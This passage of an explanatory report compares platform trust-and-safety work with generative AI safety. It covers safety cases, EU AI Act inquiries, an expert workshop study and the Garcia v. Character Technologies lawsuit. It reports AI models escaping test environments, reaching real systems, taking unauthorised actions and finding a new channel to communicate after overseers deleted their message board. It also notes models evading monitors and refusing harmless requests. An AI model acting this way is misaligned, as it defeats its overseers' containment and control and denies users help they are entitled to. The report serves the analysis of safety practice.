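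- **Containment:** a model that does misbehave cannot get out of its test environment. The developer keeps attacking its own defences to find weaknesses, and stores records of the model's actions in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring:** someone will notice misbehaviour in time to stop it. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time, the run stops automatically.

Someone outside the training team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and each can veto the run. If a new problem undermines the argument, the company pauses every affected run. After a serious incident, it investigates the cause and publishes its findings.

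The individual veto is a clear improvement on OpenAI's handling of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, when good measurements outweighed the testers' unease. A single worried leader could now stop a run. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which loses time and money whenever they use it. The guidelines partly address this by giving auditors and the company's internal oversight committee access to the safety case.

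#### Why the standard is lower than in aviation

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody designed. An aircraft maker knows what each part is for and has records of how often similar parts fail, whereas an AI developer discovers many of a model's abilities only after training it. Evidence about the last model is therefore a weaker guide to the next. Anthropic's audits, for instance, gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in its four incidents.

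It is also hard to estimate how well several protections work together. If they fail independently,

P(harm) = P(misbehaviour) × P(containment fails) × P(monitoring fails)

If each probability is one in 100, the chance of harm is one in a million. But if a misbehaving model can also get past the monitor half the time by persuading it, the chance rises 50-fold, to one in 20,000. Anthropic found evidence of this problem when it tested new monitors on its incidents. One type would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Another type, which blocks actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

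OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. At that rate, work that used to take 100 days would take about 120 on the same chips. OpenAI had resumed frontier training by 23 October, less than four weeks after the proposal, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It presumably relied on something less than a full safety case, since it had just called that an aspiration.

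In November OpenAI set out safeguards for each stage from research to public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training now takes place offline, and a run stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a halt that fast could have prevented much of the damage if anyone had noticed the problem early.

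### Would ordinary security have been enough?

Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls would have prevented many of these incidents. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, describes the Hugging Face breach as mainly a failure of containment and draws the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure. In this view, the decisive protections against both human and model intruders are the ones security teams have used for three decades.

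Anthropic's incidents fit this reading well. TechSpot reported that the company admitted a "failure of operational security". Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. Checking whether a test is connected to the internet takes far less work than writing a safety case.

This reading fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI had tried to isolate its models and they bypassed its controls, but there were earlier warnings. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents had been communicating on an internal message board since 12 May. OpenAI did not erase the board until early July, and the agents found another way to communicate three days later. If OpenAI had treated the first messages as a security breach, it might have stopped the tests in time. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios that both weak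 internal controls and unexpectedly fast progress were to blame.

Developers also cannot rely on keeping a model offline, because many customers need it to use the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online after testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. In Anthropic's simulation of the most serious incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The experts are probably right about the quickest repair, but a model that still misbehaves this often needs more than a secure test environment.

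### The EU inquiries

The European Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Two days later, its AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Both companies supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests concern the security of test environments, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. A lawyer told The Next Web that a company can be fined just for refusing such a request or giving misleading answers.

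Formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised the central legal question of whether the act applies to models that escape during testing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers both companies' incidents. The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the act uses that phrase for planned trials of a product outside the laboratory. An accidental escape hardly resembles such a trial, even though the models reached real systems.

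The Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among those risks. One way to reconcile the two articles would be to apply the duty to continued testing of models already on sale, and the exemption to models that are not.

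That reading would leave OpenAI's research prototype outside the act, because the company never intended to release it. The act would more plausibly apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, though that might depend on when the model went on sale in Europe. Data protection and computer crime laws could still apply to a break-in by either model, but they would not require a developer to review the risks before the next training run.

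## Which platform lessons hold for generative models

Many people who work on the safety of generative models once did similar work for platforms, as Dave Willner did at Facebook before moving to OpenAI. In *LA-Bound. AI In The News. What Next?*, a 2023 newsletter from the Integrity Institute, an association of platform safety workers, Sahar Massachi argued that the two jobs are much the same. Engineers who adjust a news feed change a system that nobody fully understands and monitor it through a few measurements, and much of the work on a model is done the same way. The association's *Building Integrity into AI Systems* also compares the rise of AI with that of social media in the early 2000s.

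In Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team says the team faced all at once the moderation problems that platforms had encountered over about fifteen years. Rob Leathern, who joined Facebook in 2017 and later worked on privacy at Google, was more hopeful. Writing when GPT-4 was new, he noted that discussion of AI safety had started earlier than it had for social media, where serious work on safety began only in 2017.

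These writers know both fields, but they also benefit professionally if experience in one is valuable in the other. For example, Forum AI evaluates models using standards that outside experts help write, and the essay recommends this practice.

### A study of 43 experts

For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025. The workshops covered child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Each had eight to ten participants from companies, civil society and universities. In total, 43 people from 15 countries took part.

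The participants wrote about memorable experiences with generative AI and about changes they expected within two years. They discussed how attackers might use it, then wrote optimistic stories about using it to reduce harm. Four researchers looked for common themes in the transcripts and 252 cards and stories.

All five groups expected generative AI to help both attackers and defenders, but to help attackers first. They disagreed about how much would change. Child safety experts expected AI to overwhelm their existing defences, while scam experts expected an old arms race to continue. Election experts thought attackers already had the advantage. A method that works against one kind of abuse may therefore fail against another, even within the same company.

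The study records experts' expectations rather than observed outcomes. There was only one workshop per subject, so another group of scam experts might have been more pessimistic. Most of the researchers worked for Google, and they held the workshops in its offices, which may have affected what participants said. The participants also talked more about criminals using AI than about chatbots harming their own users.

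### Vykhrest's five lessons

*What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) proposes five lessons from platforms. The "techlash" was the public turn against technology companies in the late 2010s. Antonina Vykhrest worked on safety at TikTok and human rights at the Council of Europe before joining the French Center for AI Safety. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and she argues that its developers do not have time to learn the same lessons slowly.

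Each lesson worked on platforms for a particular reason, which may or may not apply to a model.

| Lesson | What made it work on platforms | Does it apply to models? |
|---|---|---|
| Varied expertise | Specialists could shape the rules for one country or feature | Partly, because one model serves everyone |
| Early design | Designers could close a route to harm | More to the product around the model than to the model |
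| Disclosure | Companies repeated the same measures, and outsiders could see public posts | Outsiders can test a model but cannot see how people use it |
| Readiness for surprises | User reports and sharing patterns revealed new abuse | Detection is harder, but repair is often faster |
| Consulting those affected | Companies could often identify the group at risk | Less easily, because uses vary and some victims are not users |

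#### Varied expertise

Early moderation teams often removed too much or too little because they did not understand local culture. Vykhrest reports that large platforms improved when regional specialists and other experts helped make decisions. For instance, a Burmese speaker could explain to Facebook what a local insult meant, and the company could act on it in Myanmar without changing its rules in Brazil.

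Developers also consult experts, but they have to turn an expert's advice into training examples, instructions or tests. Training on one subject can change a model's answers on another. In the talk that Iyer published, Willner recalled that after OpenAI trained the first version of ChatGPT not to help plan violence or describe it graphically, the model refused to give people facts about sharks.

Vykhrest therefore wants experts to work alongside engineers throughout development, not only during red teaming. A child psychologist who sees the retrained model can notice that it now refuses to discuss bullying with a bullied child. This lesson transfers well if the experts stay long enough to see the effects of their advice. Kelley and colleagues found that this is hard in practice because few people know both how to fine-tune a model and how, say, extremists recruit.

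#### Early design

Vykhrest recommends assessing risks while a product is still an idea and then writing safety requirements for it, such as requiring it to ask the user before taking certain actions. On a platform, a safety requirement can block a route to harm completely. For example, if adults cannot message teenagers they don't know, an adult can't get around the restriction by rewording the message.

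Users can ask a chatbot anything, so its designers cannot list every use. Suppose they consider 50 subjects, 20 tasks such as summarising or giving advice, 10 kinds of user and 30 languages. That makes 300,000 combinations, and testing each ten times would take 3 million conversations. Even those tests would miss faults that appear only in long conversations, as Bing's did.

Designers have more control over the product around the model. They can decide whether a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, acts as a lover, spends a user's money or accepts users under 18. A company can review these choices much as a platform reviews a direct messaging feature.

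Vykhrest also claims that adding safety after launch is "exponentially costlier" than including it from the start. This is an exaggeration when the fix is a new filter on a hosted chatbot, but it is much closer to the truth when the model has to be retrained or its weights are open.

#### Disclosure

Platforms at first published their figures voluntarily. Leathern, who presented some of Facebook's, stands by them but says they often lacked detail. He wanted AI companies to disclose more and to find safe ways to discuss details that might help attackers.

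Outsiders can test a chatbot by sending it the same dangerous request a thousand times. This is a real advantage, but it supplies only half of what they need to know:

harmful replies = risky requests × share of replies that fail

Suppose one chatbot receives 10 million risky requests a month and gives a harmful reply to 0.1% of them, while a second receives 100,000 and gives a harmful reply to 2%. An outside tester would find that the second chatbot's failure rate is 20 times higher, but the first gives 10,000 harmful replies a month and the second gives 2,000. Only the developers know how many risky requests their chatbots receive, whereas researchers studying a platform can at least look at public posts.

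Vykhrest argues that companies have essentially one chance to earn the public's trust, so they should disclose problems before someone else does. That may be right about trust, but users who lose it do not always leave. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by more than 80% in the ten months after the GPT-4o incident. A company that expects to keep its customers either way has less reason to disclose problems. A piece in Columbia Journalism Review called for outside regulation, arguing that purely internal self-regulation does not work.

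#### Readiness for surprises

According to Vykhrest, any technology used widely enough will cause harm that nobody intended, so a company has to notice it and respond quickly. Leathern agreed with OpenAI's policy of learning from real use, but thought it would require 10 to 50 times as many safety staff. Since then, software has taken over much of the work of finding harm.

A hosted model is usually quick to repair, but its faults are harder to find than a platform's because many of the signals platforms relied on are missing.

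#### Consulting those affected

Vykhrest wants companies to pay people from at-risk groups to help design products, and to give them some authority over the result. Expert red teams may not speak these groups' languages or recognise dangers that are obvious to their members. Such people might catch problems like the one Kelley and colleagues describe, in which a model trained to avoid all subjects involving children also refuses to help those who protect children, and may lead them to use less secure open-weight models.

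Consultation is harder for a general chatbot than for a feature used by one group. Users may also approve of something that harms them, as many did when GPT-4o began to flatter them. Some victims, such as the targets of fake nude pictures, never use the product.

Willner also objected that hiring moderators who understand the culture of a group under attack, as platforms are often urged to do, means asking the targets of abuse to spend their days reading it. Paying them and giving them authority, as Vykhrest proposes, would make the arrangement fairer but no less distressing. Neither Willner nor Vykhrest cites a test of whether consultation reduces harm. Teenage users helped Instagram identify the anxiety that like counts caused, but its managers decided not to hide the counts by default.

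### From hosting harm to producing it

Hash matching worked well for child abuse images partly because people shared the same ones repeatedly. Kelley and colleagues cite an estimate that only several hundred thousand images were in circulation. A generative model can produce a new image for every request, and that image won't be on any list of known images.

In 2023 the American clearinghouse NCMEC received a million reports in one day for the first time, because of a single viral meme. Its staff could cope because software grouped the copies together. A million different pictures would have been far harder to handle, since someone might have had to examine each one to see whether it showed a real child in danger.

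The developer of a hosted model can at least block such a picture before anyone sees it. But once a user has posted one on another platform, that platform has nothing on its lists to match it.

#### The loss of network signals

Forum AI's essay explains why platforms came to rely less on the content of posts. Their first classifiers looked for forbidden words and images, and abusers evaded them by misspelling slurs or putting text inside pictures. Moderation teams then turned to behaviour. A misinformation classifier might make little use of a post's content and instead measure how fast and in what pattern people reshared it.

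Suppose a political party controls 200 fake accounts, and each asks a chatbot for one friendly comment about a candidate. The requests are harmless and probably look unrelated. If the accounts post all 200 comments under one news story within an hour, the platform can see that something is wrong. The chatbot's developer sees only the requests, because the comments are posted and shared outside the private conversations.

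The developer still has some evidence about its users, such as whether the 200 accounts share a payment card, use the same network or send nearly identical prompts. Forum AI acknowledges that OpenAI and Anthropic look for such patterns, but says they are much less informative than the signals available on a social network. The Atlantic Council's *Learning from Cybersecurity, Preparing for Generative AI* (2023) had warned that language models might struggle with abuse that depends on who is acting and how, not only on what they write.

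Platforms and developers could combine their evidence, since platforms see the comments spread and developers see who requested them. Workshop participants asked for this kind of sharing between companies. The shared database of terrorist material is a precedent, though Vykhrest points out that platforms took years to set it up. By early 2024 it held 2.3 million hashes for about 408,000 different items. But companies cannot share a hash for a comment that a model writes differently each time. They would have to exchange information about accounts instead, which is a greater threat to privacy.

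#### One answer in place of several layers

A platform might let a user's friends see a post about extreme dieting but not recommend it to strangers or accept it as an advertisement. Forum AI points out that platforms are stricter when they choose what people see, and when the audience is larger. A chatbot combines these functions, because the model both writes the material and chooses to show it.

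Forum AI describes this as partly an improvement. Moderators spent years arguing about whether posts should stay up, whereas a developer can ask what a good answer would be. If someone asks about extreme dieting, a chatbot can give accurate information, warn them about the danger and suggest a doctor. But the developer must still decide which requests the model should refuse.

### Agents and catastrophic misuse

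A harmful post usually does damage through a person who reads it and then acts, but an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, can do the damage itself. Removing a post stops more people from reading it, but removing an agent's record of a bank transfer does not return the money.

Errors also accumulate when an agent takes many steps. If it has an independent 1% chance of a harmful mistake at each of 50 steps, the chance of at least one is

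1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Asking for the user's approval, as Vykhrest suggests, would help with steps such as payments or deletions. But if the agent asks at every step, people will probably start approving without reading. The developer also has to judge actions by their context. Deleting a file is harmless if the user has another copy but disastrous if not, and the command may look the same either way. An agent can cause harm even while its developer is testing it, as the incidents of 2026 showed.

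Reducing the rate of harm may not be enough when a single case could be catastrophic. Halving the share of a platform's views that go to hate speech is worthwhile, but if a model gives usable help with a biological weapon to one person instead of two, the remaining case may still be unbearable. Platforms mainly measure averages, and neither case would show up in an average over billions of replies.

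Trust and safety offers little guidance on how much failure is acceptable. The Atlantic Council's task force, which included Willner, found that few if any companies had defined a tolerable level of failure. Companies therefore tended to spend money on harms that had caused scandals, even when other harms were more common. AI developers have gone further than platforms by setting capability thresholds in advance, though only for a few extreme risks.

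### What a model developer can do that a platform cannot

Unlike a platform, which cannot make its users kinder, a developer can change how its model behaves. In its essay, Forum AI divides harm mitigation into checks on requests, training, and checks on answers, and argues that training deserves most of the investment. If the filter on answers has to catch a great deal, something has gone wrong earlier. Forum AI would use the check on requests mainly to understand the user's situation. For example, the same question about medicine doses might come from a nurse or from someone in despair, and the check should establish which is more likely before the model answers.

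This is good advice for harm to ordinary users. For the most dangerous requests, a strict filter remains valuable because an attacker who gets past the model's training must also get past a separate program. Forum AI reports that most teams save time by showing the answer while the final check is still running, so a user may read part of a harmful reply before the software withdraws it. A developer could instead wait for the check to finish on sensitive subjects only, accepting a short delay.

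#### Applying a written rule

Models can apply written rules more consistently than a large group of moderators. OpenAI's staff got access to GPT-4 in August 2022, and within a week or two Willner and some engineers had it classifying content using a written policy. Its decisions matched Willner's more than 90% of the time. People can also change the policy and see the effect at once, without retraining thousands of moderators.

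Agreement with Willner does not guarantee accuracy, and OpenAI's own 2023 comparison was less favorable. It showed that GPT-4 did about as well as people with light training but worse than experienced moderators, according to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* Models have improved greatly since then.

Consistency is a disadvantage when the model is wrong. Suppose 100,000 posts contain a slang word that sounds like a threat but is not one. If one moderator in ten misunderstands it, they will wrongly remove about 10,000 posts, while a model that misunderstands it could remove all 100,000. Willner would still prefer the model's mistake because engineers can find and correct it, whereas moderators' biases change as staff leave and are replaced.

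Some workshop participants feared that if software removed the obvious hate speech and people handled the coded insults, executives would wrongly conclude that the software was doing the important work at a much lower cost. A company might then dismiss the people who understand the difficult cases. One participant added that easy cases help to train new moderators, who would lose that practice if software handled them.

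### Does the comparison fail altogether?

A sceptic could accept all these differences and conclude that AI developers can learn nothing from platforms. Moderators deal with what people say to each other, whereas the most serious fears about AI concern what a model might do by itself. Unlike a post, a model might also recognise that it is being tested or hide its intentions.

Willner argues that the methods for controlling models already depend on moderation. The scores in reinforcement learning come from people or other models judging which answers are better. If the judges disagree about what counts as encouraging self-harm, the model learns from inconsistent scores. The filters on requests and answers are moderation classifiers applied to models. Willner thought Gemini's pictures of people were probably the same kind of failure, in which someone wrote a rule without thinking enough about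 the cases it would cover.

Platform experience is therefore relevant to generative models, but not sufficient. It is most useful where a person misuses a model or a chatbot harms its user, because the scammers, predators and distressed teenagers involved are often the same people platforms dealt with. It is much less useful where a model pursues a task by unauthorised means. Developers then need secure test environments and technical research, which moderators never had to provide.

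Some habits from platform work carry over to generative models, such as distrusting a single favourable measurement and expecting people to use a product in unintended ways. Some platform workers also think fear of distant dangers draws money away from work on present ones. Leathern did not want companies to ignore the possibility of human extinction, but warned that talk of it sometimes distracted from practical safety work. Several workshop participants made the same complaint about research on future systems.

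### Liability for what a chatbot says

Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what other people post, but whether it protects a developer whose own model generates the harmful text is much less clear. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* became the best-known test of a chatbot company's liability, but it ended without resolving that question.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to invented characters, and he became attached to one based on *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024.

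In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) to proceed. At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so she did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death.

#### Speech and product

The companies argued that the First Amendment gave users a right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway let them rely on their users' rights but found that they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's words were speech "at this stage", so the companies could still try to persuade her later.

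She also ruled that Character.AI was a product for some purposes. A company can be strictly liable for a defective product, which means the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The ruling covered defects in the app but not the "ideas or expressions" within it. The alleged defects included missing age checks and no way to report problems, according to Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the judge's reasoning that harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

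Conway's decision stopped short of ruling that chatbot output is a product or that it is not speech, although people often describe it that way, as Forum AI's essay does.

Goldman, a law professor, thinks that the line between an app's design and its content makes no sense, because nobody can explain what is wrong with the design without discussing what the app says. The objection is strong when the alleged defect is that a character sounds too human, but weaker when it is a missing age check, which someone can identify without reading any conversations. Goldman also doubted that the government could require age checks online at all, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornography sites.

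#### Google's earlier refusal

Garcia's claims against Google show how a plaintiff can later use a company's careful decision before launch against it. The founders of Character Technologies had worked at Google on LaMDA, a chatbot model. According to the complaint, they asked to release it in 2021, and Google refused because of its safety and fairness policies. Its staff had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. The founders left, started their company and released Character.AI about a year later. Google then supplied it with computing power, and in 2024 agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license its technology and rehire the founders.

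Judge Conway held that the internal warnings, if Garcia's account was true, could support a finding that Google knew the product was defective. Goldman replied that either company might have fixed the problems after 2021, a possibility the judge could not consider so early in the case. The ruling could still discourage companies from recording their doubts, as Haugen's leak allegedly did at Meta. But Google's difficulty came from helping bring a product to market after refusing to release something similar. A company that acted on its own warning would be in a much better position.

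The judge also allowed the claim that Google had made a component of the app. Goldman feared that any company that supplies a model to other businesses could become liable for whatever they do with it. The order is somewhat narrower, since merely using similar technology that Google had made public would not be enough to support the claim. A company that supplies the actual model has more reason to worry about liability.

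A business that gives its customers a chatbot can be liable too. A Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada, which had argued that its website's chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own advice.

#### The settlement and Section 230

On 7 January 2026 a court filing revealed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

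Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Conway's decision, which does not bind other judges. The decision also provides no guidance on Section 230, because the order does not list that law among the companies' main defences.

Section 230 covers information from "another information content provider", which includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating it. A platform clearly does not create a threat that a user types, but a developer whose model composes one seems at least partly responsible for creating it. The developer could argue that the user's prompt and other people's writing shaped the reply, which is more convincing when a chatbot quotes a web page than when it invents a conversation. Character.AI is a mixed case because users write descriptions of many of its characters, though Garcia claimed that even these characters depended mainly on the company's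 programming and training data.

A developer may also find it hard to use both Section 230 and the First Amendment as defenses. FIRE, a free-speech group, argued in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that developers make expressive choices when they train a model and that the model's output conveys their expression. If a court agrees, the developer can hardly claim that the words came entirely from someone else. Goldman noted that the companies in *Garcia* avoided this difficulty by relying on listeners' rights without saying who was speaking.

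In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations, because they were TikTok's own expression. The case concerned a 10-year-old girl who died after copying a dangerous "challenge" from videos that TikTok had recommended to her. Other courts have protected recommendations, so the law is unsettled even for platforms that only choose among other people's videos.
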